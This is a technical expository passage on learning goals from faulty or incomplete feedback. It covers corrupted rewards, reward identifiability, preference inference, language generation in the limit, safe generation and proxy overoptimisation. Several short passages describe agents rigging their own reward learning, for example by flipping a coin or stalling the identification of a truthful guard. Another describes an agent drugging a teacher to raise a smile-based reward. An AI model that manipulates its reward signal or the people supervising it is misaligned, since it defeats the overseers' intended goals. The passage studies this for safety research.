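Each state has three observers, which is more than 2q, so the majority gives the true rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would see only each room's report on itself, which is 1 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 1 for the shower. Since any one of these reports could be false, four reward functions would fit them.

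The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose the hall's report on the shower were blank. The two remaining reports on the shower would disagree, but the robot could still use the reports on the kitchen. Two of those three reports give 1, so the kitchen's reward is 1 and the shower's report on the kitchen is false. The robot can then ignore the shower's report on itself and accept the kitchen's report that the shower's reward is 0.

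If two states could be corrupt, the full table would no longer be enough to determine the true rewards. The reports from the kitchen and the hall might both be false, in which case the true rewards would be 0, 0 and 1, matching the report from the shower.

Everitt and colleagues use these conditions to compare sources of information about values. An agent that watches a person act learns mainly about states the person could soon reach, so some states may have too few observers. Stories can describe any state, and the agent can hear them in many places. A supervisor can assess any state while the agent is in a laboratory the designers have made safe.

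The assumption that corruption depends on where the agent is suits faulty sensors, but not a supervisor with a false belief about showers, who would give the robot the same wrong answer in every room. The company's graders make this kind of error, and Everitt and colleagues say that such errors probably need different assumptions.

Watching a person can mislead an agent too. In one example, the agent always sees a person in state 2 choose the action that favours staying there, yet the person leaves half the time. The person may want to stay and the action is unreliable, or the person may want to leave and the agent misperceives the action whenever it is in state 2. Both explanations predict the same observations, so an agent that considers misperception less likely concludes that state 2 is better and remains there forever, even if the person wanted to leave.

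### Rewards that the agent never sees

A reward signal can also be missing. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates money to prevent malaria deaths in Africa. She usually doesn't see the result.

Such a problem can be unlearnable even when the agent knows the reward function. In Kosoy's example, the agent chooses between two actions, plus and minus. In one possible world, plus leads to a state with reward 1 and minus to a state with reward 0. In the other, the effects are swapped. The agent can change its action at any step, so no mistake is permanent, but the states look exactly alike, so it can't tell which world it is in. The mirror argument therefore applies even without false reports. The agent's rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so in one of them it loses at least half a point per step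 on average.

Kosoy's remedy is to let two states have different rewards only if some course of action would reveal a difference between them. An *instrumental state* specifies the probability of every future observation under every course of action. An *instrumental reward function* is a continuous function that assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must assign a mixture of states the weighted average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery over the states.

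Kosoy proves that instrumental reward functions are exactly the reward functions an experiment can estimate. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a bounded score for what the agent has observed by then. Every instrumental reward function has an experiment whose average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

Suppose a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can see every ball's colour and position and still not know its reward, but it can find out by testing a ball. An experiment may also do damage. Kosoy describes machinery in a closed box that makes paperclips, where opening the shutter to look inside ruins the work.

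To show that an agent can learn to act well in this setting, Kosoy assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent knows how rewards depend on the way the world works, but it has to learn how the world works, starting from a prior. For each state, it knows an experiment whose expected length is bounded. Finally, there are no traps, meaning that an agent that starts in a bad state loses only a bounded amount of reward, however far ahead it plans.

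Under these assumptions, some family of policies has an average regret per step that tends to 0 as the planning horizon grows. For a horizon of about h steps, the bound is proportional to the cube root of ln(h)/h. Lengthening the horizon from a thousand steps to a million reduces this root from about 0.19 to 0.024, which makes the bound about eight times smaller.

The experiment in Kosoy's theorem is correct by definition. If the experiment is to ask a person, the reward is the average of the person's answers, including the mistaken ones. The theorem therefore helps when answers are missing, but it doesn't correct wrong answers.

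### Ambiguity in correct data

Different reward functions can produce the same data, so the reward function can remain ambiguous even if every observation is correct. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains with unlimited data of various kinds. In the paper's model, the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state, the action and the next state, and a reward n steps ahead is weighted by γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

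*Potential shaping* is a change to the reward that often cannot be detected. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be 10 for the hall and 0 for the kitchen. A robot that walks from the kitchen to the hall gets an extra 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If it walks straight back, it gets an extra 0 − 10 = −10 one step later, which is discounted to −9 and cancels the gain. Over an endless run, the total reward changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the best actions stay the same.

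Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action leads to the kitchen or the hall with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each room gives the same average as −98 for the kitchen and 100 for the hall. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*.

A wider group of changes keeps exactly the same actions optimal. A reward function R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ if there is a function Ψ on the states such that the expected value of R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) when a is optimal in s under R₁, and is less than Ψ(s) otherwise. These changes can make an action that is slightly suboptimal under R₁ far worse under R₂.

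The table shows what some sources of data leave undetermined.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions of a person who chooses better actions more often, by a known formula | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Comparisons of all possible pieces of behaviour, with a known pattern of random error | Only the rewards of moves that cannot happen |
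| Comparisons of the same pieces without error | At least the scale of the rewards, and the rewards of moves that cannot happen |

The learner can infer more from comparisons with random error than from comparisons without it. A person who never errs reveals only which of two options is better. Under the usual model of random error, a person errs more often when the options are close in value. If the person prefers one option 73 per cent of the time, the learner can calculate that it is better by about one unit, on a scale set by the known error rate. If the person prefers it 88 per cent of the time, the difference is about two units. This works only if the errors follow the model.

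Ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. An agent that only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned can tolerate most of the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because knowing that a person prefers tea to water and water to coffee doesn't tell the agent whether to bring water or take a gamble between tea and coffee.

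Ambiguity about the rewards that is harmless in one environment can cause errors in another. Suppose the learner has settled on rewards of −98 for the kitchen and 100 for the hall when the true rewards are both 1. This makes no difference while the action leads to each room half of the time. But in a new building where the same action always leads to the kitchen, the learner values the action at −98 instead of 1.

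Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities differ in a new environment, S′-redistribution can give that action any expected reward there. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity about the reward function, because a change to it that is undetectable in one environment may be detectable in another.

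### Separating what people want from how they plan

These results assume that the learner knows how a person's behaviour depends on what they want. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people seldom fit such a model exactly. A woman who never saves for old age may care little about it and plan well, or care a great deal about it and plan badly, and her behaviour is the same either way.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a learner that has to infer both a person's reward function R and their *planner* p. The planner maps reward functions to policies, so it represents all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the person's policy π exactly, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because there is a planner that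 outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

A preference for simple explanations need not exclude such a contrived planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They describe compatible pairs that are almost as simple as possible, and another that is about as simple as the true pair. The last column of the table shows what an agent would do if it maximised the reward function in each pair.

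| Planner | Reward function | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the person's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person does |
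| The person's real planner, applied to the negative of the reward | The negative of the person's real reward | The opposite of what the person wants |

Applying the planner in a compatible pair to its reward function gives the policy, so any program for the pair also provides a program for the policy. A short addition turns the policy into any of the first three pairs, so each of them takes at most a fixed number of bits more to describe than the simplest compatible pair. The last pair is the real one with two minus signs added, which cancel.

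Complexity depends on the programming language, so the proofs assume a language in which these additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the first three. They don't prove this, because a proof would require a precise definition of "reasonable". As evidence, they point out that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple rule for deriving a person's values from their behaviour.

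The argument about the reversed pair doesn't need that conjecture. Even if the real pair were the simplest, its reverse would be only slightly longer. A ten-bit difference might lead a Bayesian learner to give one pair a thousand times the weight of the other. That ratio would never change, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. Watching the person in more environments helped with the ambiguities that Skalse and colleagues describe, but it doesn't help here. Asking the person doesn't help either if the policy includes what they say, because a planner can produce the answers too.

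One reply, based on the table, is that some of this ambiguity is harmless. If the designer only wants the agent to copy the woman, it doesn't matter that the second pair is wrong about what she values. But the designer usually wants more, such as an agent that helps her save if that is what she wants. For that, the learner has to separate her values from her mistakes.

Another reply is that a designer may have good reasons to make assumptions about people. For instance, assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones rules out the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as a mistake and observation alone cannot establish them. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's wishes and errors, and often agree.

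Like a narrow hypothesis class, normative assumptions rule out some hypotheses and may rule out the true one. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. A learner that assumes people make only random errors would wrongly conclude that the digits affect how much people value chocolate, and it would become more confident with more data.

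### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even when an observer knows an agent's goal, the agent's behaviour in one environment may not reveal what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that always takes the best decision according to an internal model of the world. The observer cannot inspect this model, but assumes that it correctly predicts the effects of decisions in the training environment.

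In the main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to know what it would choose for patients who also take a drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient. In training, two types have healthy blood pressure and three do not, so the data don't show how those three would respond to treatment if the drug made their blood pressure healthy.

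One internal model that fits all the data predicts that, with the drug, treatment A works for 20 per cent of patients and treatment B for 80 per cent. Another that fits equally well predicts 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

The data still limit the possibilities. In this example, the system's expected advantage for treatment B must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, instead of anywhere between −1 and 1. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when such limits rule out a decision. Observations from several environments can narrow the range further. If the system learns that some part of its environment has changed but not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

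They also consider a system that has learned to pursue a proxy of its own instead of the measured outcome. Without an assumption about how the two are related, the observer can predict nothing about the new environment. If the observer assumes that the system's proxy is good at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured outcome is good, the guaranteed lower limit on the advantage of treatment B falls from −0.4 to −0.64, which is still better than −1.

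### What an agent needs beyond a passive learner

Several conclusions about passive learners also hold for agents. More data cannot help an agent distinguish candidates that would produce the same observations whatever it did, and an agent can correct for false reports if it has enough reliable ones. However, the positive results for agents depend on assumptions that are either already part of Gold's model or unnecessary in it.

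One difference is that an agent has to explore to collect reports, whereas in Gold's model every case eventually appears in the stream whatever the learner conjectures. A robot that stays in the shower because the observed reward there is high never receives the kitchen's report. The proof by Everitt and colleagues uses an agent that wanders at random until it has every report. For ten states, two actions and an expected travel time of at most five steps between any two states, their upper bound on the expected time this takes is about 20 million steps.

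Exploration is safe only if the agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room with a reward of 1 at every step, the other leads to a room with a reward of 0, and neither room has an exit. The agent learns which room is which as soon as it walks through a door. By the standard of learning in the limit, it has succeeded after at most one mind change, but if it chose the wrong door, it receives 0 instead of 1 at every step from then on.

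Kosoy points out that the agent's own destruction is usually a trap of this kind. An agent might avoid traps by letting an advisor who knows about them make certain decisions. Kosoy considers it plausible that such an agent could learn with imperceptible rewards, but leaves the proof to future work.

Finally, the agent must not be able to choose what it learns about its goal from the signal. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces a 2020 conference paper, illustrates this with a hidden coin that determines which of two reward functions the agent should follow. Before looking, the agent gives each function a probability of one half. Looking would make it certain of one, but the probability it expects to give each is still one half on average. If it can turn the coin over, it can make itself certain of whichever reward is easier to obtain.

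The post calls a learning process *unriggable* if no action the agent takes can change the expected result in this way. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not affect. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. If a process is riggable, one can relabel the reward functions so that another policy is certain to do better than the agent's best policy on every one of them.

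A process that looks careful can be riggable. Suppose an agent has to find out what people want from two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If it must first identify the truthful guard and then obey his answer, it can avoid an inconvenient answer by never finishing the identification. Requiring it to ask a guard at random and obey him prevents rigging, but the agent may then obey the liar, so an unriggable process can still learn the wrong target. The post suggests that the agent could instead follow what the truthful guard would have said if asked at the start.

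A commenter on the post objects that even an uninfluenceable process gives the agent a motive to manipulate people. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change that reward function, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can still increase its reward by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

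## Acting acceptably without identifying the target

Some of the agents in the last section could act well without knowing the true reward function. The company's program may be able to do the same. If the company only wants a supply of correct answers, the program doesn't have to work out the exact standard that separates them from incorrect ones.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) turned this idea into a variant of Gold's model. The learner again has a list of candidate sets and receives a text for one of them, the target. After each item, it outputs an item that has not yet appeared, instead of naming the target. It *generates in the limit* if, from some stage on, every output is a new member of the target. The learner gets no feedback on its outputs. All the candidates are infinite, because a learner would run out of new members of a finite set.

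One of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples shows how much easier generation can be than identification. Let the class contain every arithmetic progression of integers that continues upwards forever, with or without a first member. No learner can identify the target from text, because the class contains the set of all integers along with "all integers from −1 up", "all integers from −2 up" and so on, the kind of chain used in Gold's theorem. But two examples are enough to generate new members of the target. If the learner has seen 7 and 12, the target must also contain 17, 22, 27 and so on, whichever progression it is.

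### A method for every countable class

In other classes, the learner has to take more risk. Let L₀ be the set of all natural numbers and, for each i ≥ 1, let Lᵢ contain the numbers from 0 to i and all multiples of 2ⁱ. For example, L₃ contains 0, 1, 2, 3, 8, 16, 24 and so on. Every finite set of numbers lies inside some smaller Lᵢ, so L₀ has no tell-tale and no learner can identify every target in this class. Once the learner has seen only 0, 1 and 2, no further number belongs to every candidate that fits the data.

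Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method works for every countable class, including this one. At stage t, the learner considers the first t candidates and discards any that lack an item seen so far. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it in the list. The learner outputs the smallest new member of the last critical candidate. The table shows what happens if the target is L₀ and the text lists the numbers in order.

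| Items seen | Remaining candidates | Last critical candidate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L₀ | L₀ | 1 |
| 0, 1 | L₀, L₁ | L₁ | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | L₀, L₁, L₂ | L₂ | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | L₀, L₃ | L₃ | 8 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | L₀, L₄ | L₄ | 16 |

The learner uses a different candidate at every stage and never returns to L₀, but all its outputs are in L₀. If the target were L₃ and the text began 0, 1, 2, 3, 8, the outputs would be the same. The third output, 4, would be a mistake, but every output from the fourth stage on would be in L₃.

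The proof for the general case uses the fact that only finitely many candidates come before the target in the list. Any of these that lacks a member of the target drops out when that member appears in the text. The ones that remain all contain the target, so the target is critical from then on. By definition, every critical candidate later in the list is a subset of the target. The learner then always uses the target or a subset of it, so all its outputs are correct. Unlike identification by enumeration, this method can't get stuck on a set that is too large.

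No algorithm can decide in general whether one infinite set contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing the candidates only up to a bound, which they raise as more examples arrive, so the learner needs only to test whether a given item belongs to a given candidate. However, *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) reports a finding from *Language Generation* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) that even for simple classes, the number of examples the learner needs may exceed any computable bound.

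Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for a finite list of candidates, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for the learner to output new strings from the target. Suppose the target is either the set of all strings or the set of strings of even length. No fixed number of examples can show that the target has no strings of odd length, but the learner can output new strings of even length from the start because they belong to both sets.

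### How much of the target the outputs cover

All the outputs in the table are powers of 2, which have density 0 among the natural numbers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their method may generate from ever "thinner" parts of the target. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. In an example from Mehrotra and colleagues, a program that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on counts as a successful generator of English.

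*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner has to give up coverage to be correct. The answer depends on how one measures coverage. Mehrotra and colleagues describe two measures that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei introduced in 2025.

One measure is the density of all the learner's outputs within the target. Kleinberg and Wei found a learner that generates from every countable class and whose outputs always have a lower density of at least 1/8. The lower density is the limit inferior, as n grows, of the share of the target's first n elements that the learner ever outputs.

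The other measure is based on the learner's *range* at each stage, which is the set of all items it could go on to produce without further data. By this measure, coverage can collapse repeatedly. In the class above, we can present a text for L₅ until the learner's range lies within L₅. We then switch to a text for some Lᵢ with i larger than every number shown so far, wait until the range lies within Lᵢ, and so on. The whole text lists every natural number, so the target is L₀, but the learner's range is infinitely often confined to a set of density 1/2ⁱ, for larger and larger i. Kleinberg and Wei showed, however, that a learner can recover from each collapse, so that its range infinitely often has density 1 or close to it in the target.

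### Finitely many errors

A learner can also generate correct outputs from data that are too faulty for it to identify the target. In an earlier example, the target is either all positive integers except 1 or all positive integers except 2, and the text lists every positive integer. The learner can't tell whether 1 or 2 is the false item, but any number from 3 on is a correct output for both candidates.

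Mehrotra and colleagues build on two earlier results about errors in the text. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (Ananth Raman and Vinod Raman, 2025) shows that every countable class remains generable if the text contains finitely many false items. If no item appears twice, the second half of the data so far eventually contains no false items, so the learner can use that half alone. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2026) shows that every countable class also remains generable if the text omits members of the target, even infinitely many, as long as infinitely many others appear.

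The result on missing items relies on learners whose required number of examples depends on the target but not on the order of the text. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) calls this kind of success *non-uniform* generation and distinguishes it from *uniform* generation, where one number is enough for every target in the class. If a learner is always correct after a thousand examples of the target, in whatever order, gaps make no difference to it, because any finite part of a text with gaps is also the beginning of some complete text.

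False items can make such a learner fail. In an example by Mehrotra and colleagues, the target is the set of positive integers, and the text is −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so only the first two items are false. Every other candidate contains −2 and −1, the positive integers below some limit, and all integers from −100 down. At each stage, the target is already ruled out because it lacks −2 and −1, and exactly one of the candidates the learner is considering still fits the data. The learner therefore outputs numbers from −100 down, which are all wrong.

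Mehrotra and colleagues solve this by adding to the list every set that differs from a candidate by finitely many items. The list is still countable, and a text with finitely many false items and omissions is a correct text for one of the added sets. Given this longer list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner eventually outputs only members of that set that haven't yet appeared in the text. The false items in the set have all appeared by some stage, so every later output belongs to the target. The longer list doesn't help with identification, because a learner that identified the added set would include the errors in its answer.

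### When false items never stop

Mehrotra and colleagues then allow infinitely many errors of both kinds. They measure false items by their share of the first n items in the text as n grows. The same measure would make less sense for missing items, because an item that has not appeared yet may still appear later. In their most permissive setting, the text can omit any members of the target as long as it lists infinitely many others.

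The share of false items depends on the order of the text. Suppose the target is the set of primes, and a text lists every natural number once, with the non-primes at the square positions (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) and the primes at all other positions. Only a thousand of the first million items are non-primes, and the share of false items tends to 0, even though almost all natural numbers are non-primes.

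As long as this share tends to 0, every countable class remains generable, no matter what the text omits. The learner ranks the candidates by the score described earlier, which adds a candidate's place in the list to the stage from which its error share has stayed within a threshold. The threshold is 1/4 for the first candidate and halves with each later one. It then intersects the candidates in order of rank for as long as the intersection stays infinite, and outputs a new member of the result.

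As with the learner that counts penalties, the target's score stops growing at some number p, and only finitely many candidates have scores that never rise above p. For each of these candidates, the fraction of the text outside it eventually stays within its threshold. The thresholds add up to at most 1/2, so at least half of the text lies in all of these candidates. Their intersection is therefore infinite, and the learner eventually includes all of them. The target is one of them, so every output from then on belongs to the target.

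If the share of false items does not tend to 0, a learner can fail to act acceptably even when the class is small. Take the earlier candidates with k = 10, each of which rejects the numbers that leave one particular remainder on division by 10. A text that lists every number in order fits all ten candidates, with about 10 per cent of its items false for each. Every output is wrong for one of the ten, so at least one candidate rejects infinitely many of the outputs, and the learner fails if that candidate is the target.

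Mehrotra and colleagues prove that this is the only way to fail. If the share of false items is at most c from some point on, a countable class is generable, whatever the text omits, exactly when any finitely many candidates that could all have produced the same text share infinitely many members. The learner works as before but uses the threshold c for every candidate. Any class with fewer than 1/c candidates meets the condition on shared members, because a positive share of any text that several of its candidates could all have produced must lie in all of those candidates. For example, if at most 10 per cent of the items are false, the learner can always handle nine candidates.

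A pair of candidates can pass the test if they differ so much that no text fits both, as with the even and the odd numbers when at most 10 per cent of items are false. This resembles the distance condition for identification. A pair can also pass by overlapping. "Even" and "even but not a multiple of 10" were too close to tell apart, but a learner can output 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and so on, which belong to both, without knowing which candidate is the target.

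This helps the company if its candidate targets have enough answers in common. If it trains its program on answers that graders have passed, each faulty answer among them is a false item. If these make up a steady share of the text, the guarantee for all countable classes doesn't apply, and success depends on the class.

### Why missing items do less harm

For identification, neither kind of error was always worse. For generation, false items must become rare, but the text can omit almost all of the target. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that generation penalises wrong outputs but not leaving out some members of the target. A text that lists only part of the target still gives the learner correct examples to build on, and the limit on false items ensures that correct ones make up nearly all of the text.

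Missing items matter more when the learner has to cover the target. Suppose there are finitely many false items, and the missing items have upper density at most c in the target. Mehrotra and colleagues give a learner whose range infinitely often has density at least about 1 − c in the target. The learner does not need c as an input. For instance, if the graders' records omit up to 30 per cent of correct answers, the learner's range infinitely often covers about 70 per cent or more of them.

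Infinitely many false items can reduce coverage to 0, even if their share of the text tends to 0. Suppose the class contains the set of primes and the set of all natural numbers, and a text lists the non-primes at positions 1, 4, 9 and so on, with primes everywhere else. The text is permissible for the primes, so the learner must eventually output only primes. But it is also a complete and correct text for the natural numbers. If they are the target, the learner's outputs have density 0 in the natural numbers by either measure of coverage.

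With only finitely many false items, the learner's outputs over time can still have a lower density of 1/8 in the target. Its range at each stage is less robust. When the two candidates are again the primes and the natural numbers, we can show primes until the range contains only primes, then show one non-prime, and repeat. At each stage, the non-primes shown so far could be a finite set of errors, so the learner must keep returning to the primes, even though the whole text lists every natural number.

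Both constructions depend on presenting the primes far earlier than they appear in the usual order of the natural numbers. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore also study texts that stay close to a standard order. For some fixed M, from some point on, the nth item must be either false or among the first Mn members of the target. The text with non-primes at positions 1, 4, 9 and so on breaks this rule if the target is the set of natural numbers, because for every M, the nth prime eventually exceeds Mn.

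Under this rule, if the share of false items tends to 0, some learner's range eventually always has a density close to 1/M or higher, and no learner can do better than 1/M in every class. The density of the learner's outputs over time is at least about 1/(2M). Mehrotra and colleagues compare the rule to curriculum learning, in which developers train a model on easier examples before harder ones. The company would follow the rule by presenting correct answers roughly in order of length. False items must still become rare, and identification remains impossible for many classes.

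### Outputs that are valid but harmful

So far, any member of the target has been an acceptable output. But the company may not want to give some correct answers, such as accurate instructions for forging a cheque. Anastasopoulos and colleagues model this with two unknown sets, K for the valid outputs and H for the harmful ones, each from its own list of infinite candidate sets. The data list every member of K with the label 1 and every member of H with the label 0, so an item in both sets eventually appears with both labels. The acceptable outputs are the members of K that are not in H, written K∖H.

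If K∖H is infinite, the learner must eventually output only new members of that set. If K∖H is finite, the learner must eventually output only a special symbol, ⊥, which indicates that it has no safe output.

The harmful items serve as negative examples, which usually help a learner. But the positive examples are no longer reliable, because an item first labeled 1 may later appear with the label 0. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of lists, no learner can identify K∖H.

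They also prove that, for some pairs of lists, no learner can generate safely. In a simple example, K is always the set of natural numbers. The candidates for H are the set of natural numbers and, for each n, the set Hₙ of all even numbers and all numbers up to n. If H is Hₙ, the safe outputs are the odd numbers above n. If H is the set of natural numbers, nothing is safe, so the only right output is ⊥.

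For any learner, we present data for H₁ until the learner outputs something other than ⊥, as it eventually must. We then label the next few odd numbers as harmful, continue as if H were a larger Hₙ, and wait until the learner again outputs something other than ⊥. If we repeat this forever, the data label every number as harmful, so the learner should settle on ⊥, but it outputs something else infinitely often. The argument doesn't depend on the learner's computing power, so it applies even to a learner with an oracle for deciding whether one set contains another.

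The difficulty in this example is knowing when no safe output exists. If the learner could output anything in that case, it could always output the smallest odd number that has not yet appeared, which would eventually be correct for every Hₙ. The requirement to output ⊥ rules this out. This requirement is reasonable because a real system that doesn't refuse might give a harmful answer.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification, even when the generator is not required to output ⊥. Their proof uses a safe generator to sort the candidates by inclusion, and it assumes that after some stage the generator is right about every pair of candidates. With infinitely many candidates, there may be no such stage, so the proof has a gap. The impossibility result above does not rely on this proof.

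### When safe generation is possible

Safe generation is possible for any two countable lists if K∖H is infinite for every choice of K from the first list and H from the second. The learner never has to output ⊥, and it can underestimate K and overestimate H. For K, it uses Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method, which eventually chooses only subsets of K. For H, it uses the first set in the second list that contains every harmful item seen so far, and this choice eventually contains all of H. The set may always be larger than H, but at worst the learner then avoids some safe outputs. By assumption, removing this set from the one chosen for K leaves infinitely many outputs, all of them safe.

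The same caution can fail if some pairs of candidates leave no safe members. The smallest plausible K may lie entirely inside the largest plausible H, in which case the learner would refuse even though the true K has infinitely many safe members. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that, in practice, an overly broad definition of harm can make the task intractable.

Safe generation is also possible if only finitely many members of K are harmful, even if H is infinite. All the harmful members of K eventually appear in the data. From then on, a learner that generates only unseen members of K can't output a harmful one.

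Even if the lists let the learner identify both K and H, it still has to work out whether any safe outputs remain, and no algorithm can do this for every pair of sets. Anastasopoulos and colleagues note that a learner can succeed if it can identify both sets and has an oracle that answers this question.

### Acceptable acts and better acts

These results apply to goals as well as languages if we treat the target as the set of acceptable acts. A system can generate acceptable acts without identifying the exact boundary of that set. The acts can also depend on the situation to some extent. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to a setting where the learner receives a *prompt* at each stage and must output a continuation that makes the whole string a member of the target. The learner still makes an unknown number of mistakes first, which matters if an unacceptable act can do permanent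 damage.

A generator is less useful when some acceptable acts are better than others. Suppose every correct answer is either concise or detailed, and a customer values one kind at 1 and the other at 0.6. The company's text lists correct answers of both kinds, whichever the customer prefers, so a learner can generate correct answers from it forever but can't infer the preference. Each answer is worth 1 to one possible customer and 0.6 to the other. Whatever mixture the learner produces, its average value is therefore at most 0.8 for at least one of them, who could have had 1.

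The company could instead define the target as the set of answers the customer likes best. If the text listed only those answers, the learner could generate more of them. But if the text still contains equal numbers of concise and detailed answers, half of its items are false, whichever kind the customer prefers. The two candidate targets share no members, so they fail the test for a constant share of false items, and no learner can be sure of generating the preferred kind.

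## What remaining errors cost under optimisation

If the company wants the best answer instead of any acceptable one, its program has to score answers and choose the highest-scoring one. A goal that is right almost everywhere can then fail badly. Criteria such as learning with anomalies and coarse computability limit the number or density of cases a hypothesis gets wrong, but a program that maximises a score may select one of those cases. Suppose the scores are right except on the powers of 2, where worthless answers get the top score. The errors have density 0, and only 14 of the first 10,000 answers have a wrong score, but a program that searches those 10,000 for the highest score outputs one of the 14.

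### One false approval among 1,000 options

A program must choose one of 1,000 options, numbered from 0 to 999, where option n has a true value of n/1,000. The proxy scores every option at its true value except option 0, the worst, which it scores at 1. If the program chooses at random, it gets 0.4995 on average, and the error doesn't change this because a random choice ignores the scores. If it takes the option with the highest score, it gets option 0, worth 0, when a correct proxy would have led it to option 999, worth 0.999.

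Between these extremes, the program can draw k different options at random and output the one with the highest score. The draw includes option 0 with probability k/1,000, in which case the program outputs it. Otherwise, the best of the k options is worth k/(k + 1) on average. The average result is therefore (1 − k/1,000) × k/(k + 1).

If the error is a false rejection instead of a false approval, the proxy is right about every option except the best, option 999, which it scores at 0.

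| Options drawn | Correct proxy | One false approval | One false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.4995 |
| 10 | 0.9090 | 0.9000 | 0.9080 |
| 31 | 0.9687 | 0.9387 | 0.9677 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.8911 | 0.9891 |
| 500 | 0.9980 | 0.4990 | 0.9970 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0 | 0.9980 |

The false approval lowers the average result by (k − 1)/1,000. This loss grows with the number of draws, so the average result peaks at 31 draws. The false rejection lowers the average by 0.001 in every row after the first. A program that searches harder is more likely to find the falsely approved option, and it always takes that option when it finds it. When it passes over the falsely rejected option, it takes the next best. Under full maximisation, a false rejection therefore loses at most the difference in value between the best option and the second best. That difference can be large. If only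 option 999 were worth anything, rejecting it would lose all the available value.

### Proxies that pass a strict test

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how closely a proxy must match the true values to rule out such an outcome. They define an optimiser as any process that starts with some probability on every state of the world and, as its power grows, concentrates the probability on states with nearly the highest proxy score. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if every optimiser that uses it, from every starting distribution, drives the expected true value down to the lowest value any state has.

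In the simplest version, there are finitely many states with values from 0 to 1, and the proxy may disagree with the true values on at most a share β of the states. Suppose the true values are not all equal and none of them is 1. Then some catastrophic proxy stays within this limit exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. The proof uses a proxy that gives the worst state a score of 1, as in the example above. With 1,000 states, the designer would need an error rate below 0.1 per cent to rule out every catastrophic proxy, which means no errors at all.

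A proxy needs more errors to be catastrophic if some states are perfect, with a true value of 1. If the proxy still gives one of them a score of 1, nothing can outscore it, and some optimiser will settle there. A catastrophic proxy must therefore underrate every perfect state as well as overrate a bad one. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the true values include at least three different numbers, the minimum number of errors is one more than the number of perfect states. With 50 perfect states among 1,000, the minimum is 51 errors, or 5.1 per cent of states.

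With fewer errors, the result can depend on how the optimiser breaks ties. If the company's graders pass 600 correct answers and one wrong one, an optimiser that picks among them at random will be wrong one time in 601 on average. But one that breaks ties in favour of answers that are easier to produce might choose the wrong one every time.

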